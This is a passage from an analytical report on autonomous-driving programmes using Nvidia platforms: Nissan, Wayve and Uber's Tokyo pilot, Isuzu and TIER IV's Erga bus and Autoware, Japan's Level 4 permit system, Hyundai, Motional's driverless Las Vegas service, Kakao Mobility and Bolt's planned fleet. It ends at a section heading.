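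In response, Wayve presents its "Safety 2.0 framework" as a new approach to safety for this kind of AI. It also uses GAIA to create test scenes and has developed LINGO, which uses language to train and explain driving models. Generated scenes help only with dangers that the developers think of or the model generates, and LINGO's explanations are limited as evidence in the same ways as those of Nvidia's Alpamayo.

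A better argument for Wayve is that conventional systems also use neural networks to recognise objects, so no rival can fully verify its software either, and separately tested parts can still fail in combination. The objection is therefore one of degree. It becomes important once there is no trained operator in the car, because a regulator then has to accept some other evidence that the car is safe.

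### The Tokyo pilot

Uber, Wayve and Nissan plan to launch a pilot by late 2026 in Tokyo, their first city, using the Nissan LEAF with a safety operator on board. In their joint release, they made the date subject to talks with the authorities. They did not give a fleet size, a service area or a date for removing the operator.

Among the chief executives, Wayve's Alex Kendall pointed to testing in Japan since early 2025, while Uber's Dara Khosrowshahi cited the country's shortage of drivers. Nissan's Ivan Espinosa presented the pilot as an extension of the company's work with Wayve on private cars. Wayve calls the LEAF a "global" robotaxi, but Shiraki and Leussink report in *Nissan, Uber, Wayve unveil robotaxi tie-up* that Espinosa told reporters the partners were still discussing whether to work together outside Japan.

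There was no sign by early December 2026 that the pilot had begun. In September, Nvidia still described the project as in development, and the planned start date was unchanged. The partners could still meet that date with a small launch by the end of the year, because they had an operator, a car and experience from London. The service would be supervised, and driverless operation would need separate approval under Japan's Level 4 permit system.

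Waymo may launch a driverless taxi service in Tokyo before Nissan and Wayve do. It aims to start commercial service in 2027 with the taxi-app company GO and the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Their test cars have been driving on public roads in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025, with drivers on board, and the fleet should eventually reach about 100.

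Nissan also competes with other carmakers to supply Wayve and Uber. The two companies want to offer rides in more than ten cities, but they chose Fords for London, and in June they signed a non-binding memorandum with Stellantis on Level 4 robotaxis for Europe, North America and other regions. If Nissan is slow to build its vehicle with redundant systems, Wayve and Uber can use the same software in another carmaker's vehicles.

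### The next ProPILOT

The next version of ProPILOT, Nissan's driver assistance, will also use the AI Driver, but it is a Level 2 system, according to DRIVEN Car Guide's *Nissan rolls out AI-powered driver assists*.

| | LEAF robotaxi | Next ProPILOT |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Designed for Level 4; supervised in the pilot | Level 2 |
| Prototype | LEAF | Ariya |
| Cameras | All-round view, number not given | 11 |
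| Radars | All-round and forward, number not given | 5 |
| Lidars | 1, facing forwards | 1, on the roof |
| Main computer | Two Nvidia Thors | Unconfirmed |
| First market | Tokyo, through Uber | Japan, in selected production cars |
| Planned start | Late 2026 | Financial year 2027 |

Nissan set the launch date in April 2025, as reported in CleanTechnica's *Nissan to Launch the Next Generation of Autonomous Driving Technology* (2025), and had not changed it by March 2026. Nissan's financial year 2027 runs until 31 March 2028, according to Carsifu's *Nissan to launch next-gen ProPILOT with AI by 1Q28*, so a car that went on sale in early 2028 would still be on time. Nissan began demonstrating the system in central Tokyo in September 2025 (Nissan, 2025).

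ProPILOT combines Wayve's software with Nissan's Ground Truth Perception, which uses the lidar. Nissan says the lidar detects objects farther away than cameras can, which helps at high speed and at night. At 100 km/h a car covers nearly 28 metres a second, so another 50 metres of warning gives it almost two more seconds to brake. Wayve does not mention Ground Truth Perception in its account of the robotaxi, so the two vehicles may use their lidars differently.

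It is unclear whether ProPILOT will run on Nvidia hardware. In March, Nvidia linked Nissan to Hyperion only for Nissan's Level 4 programme. Using Thor chips in both systems would let Wayve maintain one version of its software, but a supervised car does not need two of them, and a cheaper computer would make more sense in a small family car.

The plans for ProPILOT are much larger than those for the robotaxi. Nissan wants to offer ProPILOT in a broad range of models and in markets including Japan and North America, according to Tarantas News' *Nissan to integrate Wayve AI into next-generation ProPILOT by 2027*. The article describes Nissan as the first carmaker to commit to using Wayve's AI on a large scale, though that phrase doesn't specify how many cars. The first launch covers only selected models in Japan.

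Nissan will not have the software to itself for long. In September 2026 Mercedes-Benz agreed to put the AI Driver in production cars within two years, also as driver assistance (Popa, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*). More customers would give Wayve more income, and more driving data if the carmakers agree to share it. Nissan would benefit from better software but would find it harder to advertise ProPILOT as something its rivals lack.

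### What Nissan can afford

Nissan lost 671 billion yen (about $4.5 billion) in the financial year to March 2025. In May 2025 it announced it would cut 20,000 jobs and reduce its plants from 17 to 10 by financial year 2027, when the new ProPILOT is due.

Buying software suits a carmaker in Nissan's position because it avoids paying to develop a complete driving system, while Wayve can spread the cost of training the AI Driver over several customers. The Tokyo pilot should also cost Nissan little, since it uses an existing model and Hinomaru Kotsu will look after the cars.

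Turning the prototype into a production robotaxi would be the expensive step. Backup steering and brakes need their own engineering and crash-safety work, which is hard to justify for a few dozen cars, and neither Uber nor Hinomaru Kotsu has announced an order. Nissan has a clearer way to make money from ProPILOT because it can charge for it in cars it already sells. If money gets tighter, Nissan will probably protect ProPILOT's funding and keep the robotaxi as a small pilot until someone commits to buying a fleet.

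## Isuzu, TIER IV and the driverless bus

Isuzu and TIER IV are developing a driverless version of the Erga, Isuzu's full-size city bus, for fixed routes. Isuzu builds the vehicle, TIER IV supplies the driving software and Nvidia supplies the Thor chip.

Their main motive is a shortage of drivers. The Nihon Bus Association, the industry's trade body, has estimated that Japan will have 93,000 bus drivers in 2030, 28% fewer than the 129,000 it needs. Operators are already cutting routes. Isuzu faces the same problem in freight, where Japan may be unable to move up to 25% of current volume by 2030, according to News On Japan's *Isuzu Begins Full Development of Second-Generation AI Truck*. The company wants to introduce Level 4 trucks in financial year 2027.

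### One route instead of a whole city

A bus drives the same few kilometres all day, whereas a robotaxi has to handle every street in its service area and stop wherever a passenger asks. Engineers can therefore survey every junction on the bus's route and practise each stop hundreds of times. If one turn is too difficult, the operator can move the route or ask the city to change the signals.

But the vehicle is harder to drive. A bus about 2.5 metres wide often has to cross the centre line to pass a parked car. It also has to brake gently because many passengers are standing. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, a bus needs about 32 metres to stop from 35 km/h and 64 metres from 50 km/h, so its sensors have to detect hazards earlier than a taxi's.

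A driverless bus also has to handle the driver's other duties, such as opening and closing the doors and displaying the destination (The Straits Times, *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027*, 2026).

### The Erga and the Hiratsuka trial

Isuzu showed an automated version of its electric Erga, a bus roughly 11 metres long, in Tokyo in late 2025. KatadataOTO's *Isuzu Begins Testing Autonomous Erga EV, Set for 2027 Introduction* lists the electric model's specifications as a 242 kWh battery, a range of up to 360 kilometres and room for 68 passengers. The bus has 20 seats, including the driver's, so almost 50 people may be standing.

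The automated bus has lidar and radar, but KatadataOTO does not give the number of sensors or mention cameras. The bus would need cameras to read traffic lights, unless the lights transmit their state by radio.

Isuzu planned to test the bus until January 2026 on an existing route from the south exit of Hiratsuka Station, south-west of Tokyo. The trial was to include night driving, cashless payment and passengers. KatadataOTO's subheading describes the bus as driverless, but the article puts it at Level 2, so a driver still had to supervise. The trial may have used an earlier system, because the article does not mention TIER IV or Thor and the trial was due to end before the two companies announced the Thor version.

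Yoshiki Yashiro, of Isuzu's public relations group, told KatadataOTO that the company would start using the automated bus in 2027 and that "there will be no driver".

Toyota (2025) announced that it and Isuzu would develop a fuel-cell bus on the electric Erga's flat-floor platform, with production due to start in the year to March 2027. A driving system that works on the electric Erga could probably move to the fuel-cell bus with modest changes. A diesel bus would need more retuning because it responds differently to the accelerator.

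### Whether the buses are in service

In September Nvidia wrote that TIER IV and Isuzu "are deploying" Level 4 buses. The two companies had already announced the "deployment" of such buses, in electric and diesel Erga models, in a joint release on 17 March (TIER IV, 2026). Kato Shinpei, TIER IV's founder and chief executive, even said in the release that safe and scalable public transport was no longer a goal but a reality.

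The companies say in their joint release that the buses "will feature" Thor, but they name no route, operator or starting date. Zigwheels' *Isuzu unveils level-4 autonomous driving bus based on ERGA platform* described the buses as newly developed and not yet in use. Nvidia had described the work as "development" a day before the joint release.

"Deploying" most likely means preparing the buses for service, because Isuzu's target is 2027. The Straits Times also reported in July that Japan had tested Level 4 only on small vehicles or with a driver on board, which would rule out a full-size Erga running without staff.

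Japan's economy ministry plans trials of driverless public buses from financial year 2027, which starts in April. It took applications from bus operators, vehicle makers and developers of remote monitoring until 29 July. Isuzu's date would fit the programme, but the report came out before applications closed, so it does not show whether Isuzu will take part.

The city of Saga, in southern Japan, is running an automated bus that charges fares. It makes six round trips a day between the main station and a sports park until 22 December, according to バスマガジン's *全区間レベル4相当で初の有償運行！ 佐賀の自動運転バスが社会実装へ前進!!* (2026). The magazine calls the service "Level 4-equivalent" over the whole route, which in Japan usually means that the software does all the driving but a person on board remains responsible. The magazine files the story under BYD, so the bus is probably a BYD, not an Isuzu.

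### How Autoware drives

Kato began Autoware at Nagoya University, and its developers released the code in 2015. An international foundation now oversees it, and TIER IV sells a commercial version called Pilot.Auto. Unlike Wayve's single network, Autoware is a set of programs that pass messages to one another:

1. **Map.** Before service starts, a survey vehicle records the route as a cloud of three-dimensional points. Engineers add lanes, stop lines, crossings and the positions of traffic lights.
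2. **Localisation.** The bus compares its lidar measurements with the stored points to find its position, usually to within centimetres. Wheel speed and motion sensors fill the gaps between lidar sweeps.
3. **Perception.** Neural networks detect vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and other programs track them and predict where they will go. A camera checks the colour of each mapped traffic light.
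4. **Planning.** One program chooses the lanes. Others apply rules for junctions, crossings and obstacles, and produce a path with a speed at each point.
5. **Control.** The last stage converts the path into steering and acceleration. An interface written for each vehicle model passes these commands to its electronics.

The standard localisation method, the normal distributions transform, divides the map into small cells and summarises the points in each by their average position *μ* and their spread *Σ*. The program then guesses where the bus is, places every new lidar point *x* on the map accordingly, and adds up a score:

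score = sum of exp(−½ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

The method adjusts its guess of the position until the score stops rising. If the map's points on a wall have a spread of 5 centimetres, a new point 5 centimetres from their average scores 0.61, while one 15 centimetres away scores 0.01. Even a small error in position therefore lowers the total sharply. The method works poorly where the surroundings have changed, for example after heavy snow, or look the same for a long way, as in a tunnel.

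Wayve's main objection to detailed maps, the cost of surveying a whole city, matters much less for a single bus route.

### Learned models and open code

On 19 March TIER IV (2026) announced that it would add larger AI models, Nvidia's Alpamayo and Cosmos, to this structure. AutoTechInsight's *Tier IV accelerates autonomous driving collaboration with Nvidia using Alpamayo and Cosmos* reports that the models will go into both Autoware and Co-MLOps, a platform where companies share training data.

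The 10-billion-parameter model Alpamayo 1 is to serve as a reasoning layer, which could recognise, for example, that a worker is waving traffic past a closed lane. Such situations are hard to capture in a fixed rule. TIER IV would probably have to distil Alpamayo 1 into a smaller model for the bus or use it mainly in development. TIER IV and its partners are also testing end-to-end models, including in Tokyo, and contributing what they learn to Autoware.

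Open code gives a bus operator some protection if its supplier fails or raises prices, because another company can take over the software. The new supplier would still need the route maps, the vehicle interface and engineers who know the system. Pilot.Auto may also contain parts that are not in the public version.

Open code helps an inspector mainly by letting them read the rule that decides when the bus stops at a crossing. After an incident, an independent laboratory could run the same version of the software on the recorded sensor data and see whether localisation, perception or planning failed first. Neural networks are much harder to inspect, even when their code is public, so openness will help inspectors less as TIER IV moves more decisions into learned models.

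TIER IV also plans to design its own AI chip for Autoware and publish the compiler, the program that translates models into instructions for the chip. The company says the chip will complement existing high-performance computers. If the plan succeeds, chipmakers could build alternatives to Thor, but Thor is still the announced computer for the Erga.

### Japan's Level 4 permits

Japan has allowed Level 4 services on public roads since April 2023. An operator has to satisfy several authorities:

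1. **Supervised tests.** A company can test on public roads without a Level 4 permit as long as a driver is ready to take control and the vehicle meets the ordinary rules. Passenger trials such as Hiratsuka's can therefore come before any driverless approval.
2. **Vehicle approval.** The transport ministry checks the automated driving system against safety standards. It approves the system for stated operating conditions, including the route, speed and weather.
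3. **Operating permit.** The operator submits a plan to the public safety commission of the prefecture, which oversees the police. The plan covers where and when the vehicle will run, who will supervise it and what staff will do after a breakdown or crash. The commission consults the local mayor before deciding.
4. **Passenger licence.** A company that charges fares also needs the usual permission to run a bus or taxi business. An established bus company already has this, though it may need approval for a new route.

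The ministry approved a TIER IV system for a logistics site in Sagamihara in October 2023. A year later it approved the company's Minibus, a much smaller vehicle than the Erga, for a route in the city of Shiojiri at up to 35 km/h. The first Japanese permit covered a cart running at 12 km/h on a former railway line in Eiheiji. The ministry approves a particular vehicle for particular conditions, so neither TIER IV approval extends to the Erga. The companies can reuse software and test methods, but they have to show that the longer, heavier bus stops and turns safely.

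The Minibus has also had at least one accident. On 27 February 2026 a Minibus 2.0 carrying a driver and two passengers hit the kerb of a median strip near Shin-Kiba Station in Tokyo, but nobody was hurt. It was running as a Level 2 service, and the metropolitan government could not say whether the software or the driver was steering, according to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*. The government postponed a trial on a city bus route due to start two days later because the trial used the same type of system.

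### The staff a driverless bus still needs

Under a Level 4 permit, a supervisor has to watch the bus, either on board or from a control room. If the supervisor is remote, the operator also needs staff who can go to the vehicle. When something blocks the road, the bus stops safely on its own and the supervisor sends someone out.

TIER IV studied this work for NEDO, a Japanese government research agency. In *自動運転サービス支援道の開発（一般道）* (TIER IV, 2026) it counted 240 occasions in a trial in the year to March 2025 when a person had to take over:

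| Cause | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a display about approaching bus rapid transit vehicles | 70 | 29% |
| Getting round parked vehicles | 42 | 18% |
| Getting round roadworks | 24 | 10% |
| Giving way to surrounding traffic | 21 | 9% |
| Other causes | 83 | 35% |

These figures show why the bus needed help but not how often, because TIER IV does not give the distance driven. The most common problem was specific to one type of display, and better software should fix it. Parked vehicles and roadworks, which can appear on any route, caused more than a quarter of the interventions.

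They also threaten the economic case for the bus. With one remote supervisor per vehicle, ten buses need ten supervisors, as many as the drivers they replace, plus staff on call for breakdowns. If each supervisor could handle three buses, four would be enough. A job without driving would also be easier to fill, but the large saving depends on one person watching several vehicles.

TIER IV proposes to warn supervisors earlier by having roadside equipment and other connected vehicles report a parked lorry before the bus reaches it. The supervisor could then help the bus pass without stopping. TIER IV built a mock-up of a control room for three or more buses and interviewed at least seven organisations, but left tests with real vehicles for later. It also lists changes to the law among the remaining tasks. Isuzu could therefore meet its target with a first driverless Erga in 2027 and still do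 little to relieve the shortage.

### TIER IV's robotaxis and the Munich bus

TIER IV has done some taxi work, including trials in Tokyo in late 2024 with a person on board. Just Auto's *Tier IV backs Turing Drive* lists robotaxi operations among the uses of Pilot.Auto, alongside factories, freight and public transport, without giving their locations. In its September survey of robotaxi technology, Nvidia mentioned only the Isuzu buses under TIER IV's name. Buses are the more developed part of the company's work with Nvidia.

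On 15 October 2026, TIER IV and the Technical University of Munich (TUM) announced a joint Autoware research centre. On 21 October, the day of Nvidia's Berlin event, TIER IV announced that it and TUM would use Hyperion for Level 4 driving in Germany.

The centre will support RISE, a TUM-led project to prepare automated buses and shuttles for regular service. TUM announced the opening of the project's Munich site in *Autonomous Public Transportation* (2026), and Ince reported in *Autonomes Fahren in München* (2026) that the shuttles would be tested in dense city traffic. The project has a budget of €20 million over three years, with support from the federal transport ministry.

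The German manufacturer MAN is supplying the bus and fitting the electronics that let software steer and brake it. TUM is choosing the sensors and adapting Autoware, using experience from Japan. TIER IV said in November that the partners plan to test the bus on closed ground, then run it with safety staff on board on routes of the city's transport company, MVG. If TUM designs its own sensor layout, the bus may use Hyperion's computers without following the whole architecture.

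The Munich bus will test whether Autoware can work on another maker's bus and another country's roads without years of rework, as Kato is counting on it to do. In *Tier IV Eyes 30 Pct Global Share in Level 4 Self-Driving* (2026), an interview with the Jiji news agency, Kato set a target of 30% of the world market for Level 4 software in the 2030s and predicted that TIER IV could catch up with the most advanced technology in one to two years. That looks very optimistic for a company whose German bus will start with safety staff and whose Japanese bus has no announced route.

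## Hyundai, Kia and Motional

Hyundai Motor Group, which includes Kia, already carries paying passengers in driverless robotaxis in Las Vegas through its subsidiary Motional. Those robotaxis probably don't use a Hyperion computer. The cars Hyundai plans to build with Nvidia are for private buyers, need a supervising driver and are not due until 2028.

### A firm half and an open half

The March agreement covers Nvidia technology for driving automation at Level 2 and above in selected cars, but the companies agreed only to explore further work together on Motional's robotaxis. Jensen Huang blurred this difference in his GTC keynote by presenting Hyundai as a partner in Nvidia's robotaxi-ready platform.

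Hyundai's version of the press release ends with a notice, absent from Nvidia's, that the terms were still under discussion and that the companies would settle the structure, scope and timeline in a separate agreement. Hyundai also wrote that it aimed to "fully internalize" self-driving technology and would keep developing its own system in parallel.

Hyundai and Nvidia have worked together since 2015, according to Nvidia's partner page for Hyundai. In October 2025 they announced a data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training Hyundai's models, and Hyundai said it expected to build driver assistance on Nvidia's Thor chip, as AAP's *Hyundai Motor Group Announces NVIDIA Blackwell AI Factory* reported. This was five months before Hyundai appeared in the Hyperion announcement.

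The group now has four driving programs in or near its vehicles:

| Vehicles | Driving software | Nvidia hardware | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars, from 2028 | Nvidia | Hyperion 10 | Planned |
| Private cars, from late 2029 | Atria AI, from Hyundai | Hyperion 10 sensor layout; computer unconfirmed | In development |
| Ioniq 5 robotaxi | Motional | None confirmed | Driverless paid rides in Las Vegas |
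| Kia PV5 van | Kakao Mobility | Two Thors, Hyperion design | Memorandum signed |

### Driver assistance from 2028

Hyundai gave dates for the Nvidia cars on 11 September 2026, at a press event near Seoul. It plans to sell Level 2+ cars with Nvidia's computer and driving software in the first half of 2028 and "Level 2++" cars in the second half, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029*. Hyundai uses "Level 2+" for Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and "Level 2++" for Level 2 systems that also allow this on city streets.

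Hyundai did not name a model. A 2028 car would be too late to compete with the assisted driving that Tesla and several Chinese carmakers already sell, unless Nvidia's software is better by then than theirs is now. Park Min-woo, who heads the group's vehicle software division, seems worried about falling behind, and told reporters at the event that cars without automated driving would soon be hard to sell, perhaps as early as 2027 or 2028.

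### 42dot and Atria AI

Park also runs 42dot, Hyundai's software subsidiary, which is developing Atria AI with his division. Like Wayve's AI Driver, Atria is an end-to-end system. Hyundai plans to put it in Level 2++ cars in the second half of 2029, about a year after the Nvidia version.

This is a substantial delay. In July 2025 Hyundai planned to release a Level 2+ car with Atria in the last quarter of 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai to Mass-Produce Vehicle Integrating Autonomous Driving and SDV Technologies by 2028*. The 2029 system is meant to do more, so the two dates don't refer to quite the same product, but Nvidia's software will now reach Hyundai's customers first.

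The plan changed along with the management. 42dot's chief executive, Song Chang-hyun, left suddenly in December 2025, according to The Korean Car Blog's *Hyundai Targets Tesla With Commercialization-First Autonomous Driving Strategy Under Park Min-woo*. Hyundai (2026) announced Park Min-woo's appointment in January. Park had worked on Tesla's Autopilot and then in Nvidia's self-driving division, so he already knew the software of Hyundai's new supplier.

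Park said the 2029 date was deliberate. The team could have moved faster, he said, but might then have released a half-finished Level 2++ system (최, 2026, *"자율주행없는 車 안팔린다"…현대차, 엔비디아 협업·아트리아AI 개발로 '투트랙'*). Nvidia's software gives Hyundai something to sell in the meantime, and 42dot's engineers can concentrate on Atria. Park said Hyundai was not leaving its fate to Nvidia.

The reasoning is sound within limits, but a company whose project had fallen behind could also use it as an excuse. Chung Euisun, the group's executive chair, was blunter in December, when he admitted that Hyundai lags behind Tesla and Chinese cars in self-driving (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*). He blamed slow cooperation between hardware and software developers, and expected Hyundai to catch up in about two years.

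Atria competes directly with Nvidia's driving software, since both are meant to provide Level 2++ in Hyundai's cars. It competes much less with Nvidia's other products, because Hyundai needs chips to train Atria and a computer to run it in the car, and Nvidia could supply both. Hyundai is mainly trying to replace Nvidia's software, whereas BYD is developing a replacement for Nvidia's chip.

42dot has also started developing a vision-language-action model, the same type as Nvidia's Alpamayo. In September it was testing the model in simulation and planned to try it in real cars between late 2026 and early 2027.

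### The data cycle

최 describes how Hyundai has set up the data loop at the centre of its agreement with Nvidia:

1. **Collect.** About 40 dedicated cars drive day and night, and each gathers more than 80 hours of data a week. They look for roadworks, bad weather, sudden lane changes and vehicles parked in side streets.
2. **Select.** Software picks out the situations that the driving model misread or found difficult, so that training concentrates on them. Engineers call this hard example mining.
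3. **Train.** The developers retrain the model on the enlarged collection. Teams in South Korea and the United States hand the work over to each other so that it continues around the clock.
4. **Simulate.** Recorded drives become three-dimensional scenes in which the model can face the same danger repeatedly.
5. **Update.** The improved model goes back into the cars, which then record new difficulties.

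Kwon Jeong-hyeon, who runs the group's autonomous-driving development centre, said that the speed of this loop is the product of scale, quality, efficiency and operations. A company that doubles its data gains nothing if the share that is useful halves. If any factor is close to zero, the loop stops.

Hyundai's weak point for now is how little driving data it collects. Forty cars each recording 80 hours a week produce about 166,000 hours a year. At an average of 40 km/h, that is under 7 million kilometres a year. Hyundai would need 24 years at that rate to match the 160 million kilometres that Lee gives for Waymo in mid-2025. Tesla had about 7 billion miles (11 billion kilometres) by the end of that year.

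Hyundai expects to overtake its competitors' totals within five years of starting mass production in earnest. This is possible on paper, since Hyundai and Kia sell more than 7 million vehicles a year, and a million suitable cars driving 12,000 kilometres each would cover 12 billion kilometres annually. But most of those kilometres will be uneventful, and Tesla's total will grow too. Hyundai would also need customers to buy the system and consent to sharing their data, and Kwon himself called the group's size only potential.

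The first production cars in the loop will run Nvidia's software, but Park says data from the collaboration will also go into developing Atria. Hyundai is making this easier by standardising the sensors of Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional on the Hyperion 10 layout. The shared layout lets the companies pool recordings without correcting for different camera positions. Hyundai calls the pool a "data union" and wants to open it to organisations outside the group.

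WardsAuto reported that Hyundai would put Atria, its own software, on vehicles in South Korea by the end of 2026 to collect data on rare situations. This data collection does not bring forward the 2029 launch.

### Motional before the restart

Hyundai and the car-parts supplier Aptiv formed Motional in 2020 as an equal joint venture. The company began offering rides in Ioniq 5s through Lyft in Las Vegas, and made deliveries for Uber Eats in Santa Monica. In October 2022 it signed a ten-year agreement with Uber, and that December it began offering rides through Uber's app in Las Vegas (Motional, 2022). Operators sat behind the wheel in all these passenger services. Motional had hoped to remove them in 2023.

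Motional nearly ran out of money. Aptiv decided in early 2024 to stop funding the company, and Hyundai stepped in with almost $1 billion. It invested $475 million in Motional and paid Aptiv $448 million for part of its stake. The deal left Hyundai with about 85% of Motional, according to BriefGlance's *Hyundai and NVIDIA Deepen Alliance in Autonomous Driving Arms Race*.

In May 2024 Motional cut about 40% of its staff, stopped its commercial services and postponed its driverless launch. It used the pause to rebuild its software around learned driving models, replacing a system that relied more on separate programs and hand-written rules. Like Wayve's software, the new system is harder to inspect than the old one.

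Motional has done some work on that problem. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it developed the Concept-Wrapper Network, which ties a driving model's decisions to concepts that people recognise, such as an obstacle ahead. Motional's *Put to the Test* covers the safety reviews that outside organisations and partners completed before the driverless launch. One reviewer, TÜV SÜD, assessed how Motional builds its safety case. This assessment is useful, but it covers the company's method and does not measure how often its cars crash.

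Hyundai may eventually combine Motional's software with 42dot's. In January 2026, Yoo Ji-han, then head of the group's autonomous-driving development centre, said the companies were considering sharing data and merging models, and that Hyundai ultimately wanted to use Atria for Level 4 (Financial News, 2026). If that happens, Motional's robotaxis would use more of Hyundai's own software and have less need for Nvidia's.

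### Driverless rides in Las Vegas

Motional returned to Uber in Las Vegas in March 2026, three days before Nvidia's announcement, again with an operator behind the wheel. Insurance Journal (2026) reported at the time that the companies expected to start a driverless service by late 2026. They started it on schedule, on 2 December, after Motional's delays in earlier years.

Passengers who request one of four ordinary Uber services may get an Ioniq 5 at the usual fare, and can ask for a car with a driver instead. The cars run from noon to 10 p.m. daily. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) notes that they serve pick-up points on the Strip, downtown and in some shopping districts, but not at the airport.

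The service is very small. It launched with "a handful" of cars, according to Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, and fewer than two dozen, according to AiSeek's AI-generated news summary, *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026). If 20 cars each completed two rides an hour for ten hours a day, they would provide 400 rides a day.

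Motional aims to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026, a spokesperson told Dnistran. That figure does not measure the size of the passenger service, because it includes test cars and Motional has no date for driverless rides in Pittsburgh. AiSeek reports that faster growth depends on cheaper sensors and computers and on a new vehicle platform, which Motional expects to develop with Hyundai.

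Little evidence exists yet about the service's safety. Motional has driven more than a million miles autonomously in Las Vegas, but that total includes the years with operators on board, and the company has not disclosed the driverless share. Even a million driverless miles would be far too few to measure the rate of fatal crashes. Minor collisions are more informative at this stage, so the reports Motional must file on certain crashes with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, will be a better guide than its mileage.

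Neither Nam nor Dnistran says who made the Ioniq 5's main computer. It probably isn't Nvidia's Thor, because Nvidia's September survey names the Nvidia computers in several other companies' robotaxis but mentions only possible further work with Motional. Motional's next vehicle is more likely to use Hyperion, given the group's plan for common sensors.

### Nevada's rules

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in 2011 and has allowed cars with no human driver since 2017. A driverless car in the state must obey traffic law and be able to reach a safe state if its system fails. It must also meet federal vehicle standards or have an exemption. The Ioniq 5 robotaxi keeps its steering wheel and pedals and has federal certification, so Motional did not need to request an exemption.

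A company that carries paying passengers also needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority. *Motional Robotaxi Ride in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) reports that Motional already had commercial approval in September, while it still had safety drivers on board. AiSeek reports that current permits allow up to 7,000 robotaxis across all operators in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, over the next 12 months. Motional has two dozen cars at most, so permits don't limit its fleet.

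### South Korea's permits and the failed test

South Korea requires more checks before a car goes on the road. A developer needs a temporary operating permit from the transport ministry, and the Korea Automobile Testing and Research Institute (KATRI) tests whether the car meets the conditions. The permit normally covers driving with a safety operator, and removing the operator requires further approval. Companies that want to charge fares also need permission to run a service in one of the pilot zones that a 2020 law created. Since March 2025, companies have been able to get Level 4 vehicles certified for sale to businesses, but ordinary buyers still cannot buy them.

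The ministry is now running a much larger trial in the south-western city of Gwangju. It planned to put the first car on the road on 30 November 2026 and to have 120 by the end of the year and 200 by January (Ko, 2026, *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial*). Safety drivers will stay on board through the first half of 2027.

Hyundai had planned a Level 4 pilot in the city by the end of 2026, but it failed KATRI's driving test on 2 December, the day Motional went driverless in Las Vegas. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future* that Hyundai had to postpone its demonstration. Lee does not explain what went wrong, and a single failed test may have a trivial cause, but the result is awkward for a group that wants to replace Nvidia's software with its own within three years.

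Motional's software and Hyundai's domestic system are separate products, and Motional had been testing in Las Vegas for years, so the two events do not show that Nevada is too lenient or South Korea too strict.

Lee puts South Korea about two years behind China in automated driving and blames strict regulation and a lack of road data. An industry official quoted in the article called Nvidia's platform a pragmatic way to buy time for Atria, but warned that foreign competitors could pull further ahead in the meantime. The official also thought Hyundai's factories and sales network would let it spread the technology quickly once the software was good enough.

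### Kakao Mobility and the Kia vans

Kia has another route to a robotaxi, which uses Hyperion more directly. On 9 November 2026 Kakao Mobility, which runs South Korea's leading taxi app, signed a memorandum with Nvidia on Level 4 technology for Kia's purpose-built vans. *Nvidia's Korea deals proceed despite Jensen probe* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they signed it at Nvidia's AI Day in Seoul.

Kakao Mobility is developing the driving software, an end-to-end model. It plans to run the model on a control unit with two Thor chips and to use Hyperion as the reference for connecting the computer, sensors and vehicle. It will also use Nvidia's Halos safety technology in development and testing, as iNews24's *카카오모빌리티, 엔비디아와 레벨4 자율주행 기술 고도화 협력* (2026) reports. Hyperion 10 also uses two Thors, but Kakao Mobility makes its own sensor kit, so the finished van may not have all of Nvidia's 38 sensors.

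Under a separate agreement made in July, Kia and Kakao Mobility are to run trials with Kia's electric van, the PV5, and jointly develop a version designed for driverless taxi services. A van suits this work because it has more room than a car for passengers, luggage and extra electronics.

*Kakao Mobility and Nvidia partner on L4 autonomous driving* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the project will start from Kakao Mobility's operations in Seoul. Kakao Mobility already runs automated taxis at night in the Gangnam district, where it collects driving data. Those taxis are not the planned Hyperion vans, and the memorandum included no vehicle order or launch date. Kakao Mobility has the advantage of existing passengers, but it still has to finish the software and get the vans through the same approval system that stopped Hyundai in Gwangju.

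## Bolt and its planned European fleet

Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing company, plans to run at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe, using Nvidia's computers and driving software. It had not placed a firm order when it announced the fleet in September 2026. The first step is to collect driving data in Madrid in 2027.

### From one line in March to a named fleet

Bolt and Nvidia planned to combine data from Bolt's ride-hailing and car-sharing fleets with Nvidia's Alpamayo and Cosmos models and its simulation tools, and to run the resulting software on Hyperion, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. EV Magazine's *Bolt and NVIDIA* adds that Alpamayo was to help the software adapt to different traffic habits across Europe. In March Nvidia did not name a carmaker or city for Bolt's fleet, or say how many vehicles it would have.

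Bolt announced the Lucid cars on 17 September and the driving software on 21 October, at Nvidia's Berlin event.

| | March | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | None named | Cars on Lucid's Midsize platform | Future Lucids; model for Madrid not named |
| Number | None | At least 25,000 | At least 25,000 |
| Computers and sensors | Hyperion | Hyperion "expected" | Hyperion |
| Driving software | To be developed with Nvidia's models | Not announced | Alpamayo Stack, tuned for European roads |
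| First location | Europe | Major European cities | Madrid |
| First date | None | None | 2027, for data collection |

Bolt may have scaled back its ambitions for the software. In March, Bolt and Nvidia seemed to be planning to build a new driving system together from Nvidia's models. In September Bolt said it would bring in autonomous-driving partners later, and in October it chose a product that Nvidia also offers to carmakers (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). Adapting an existing system is more realistic for a company that has never run a driverless car service.

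### A target without a delivery schedule

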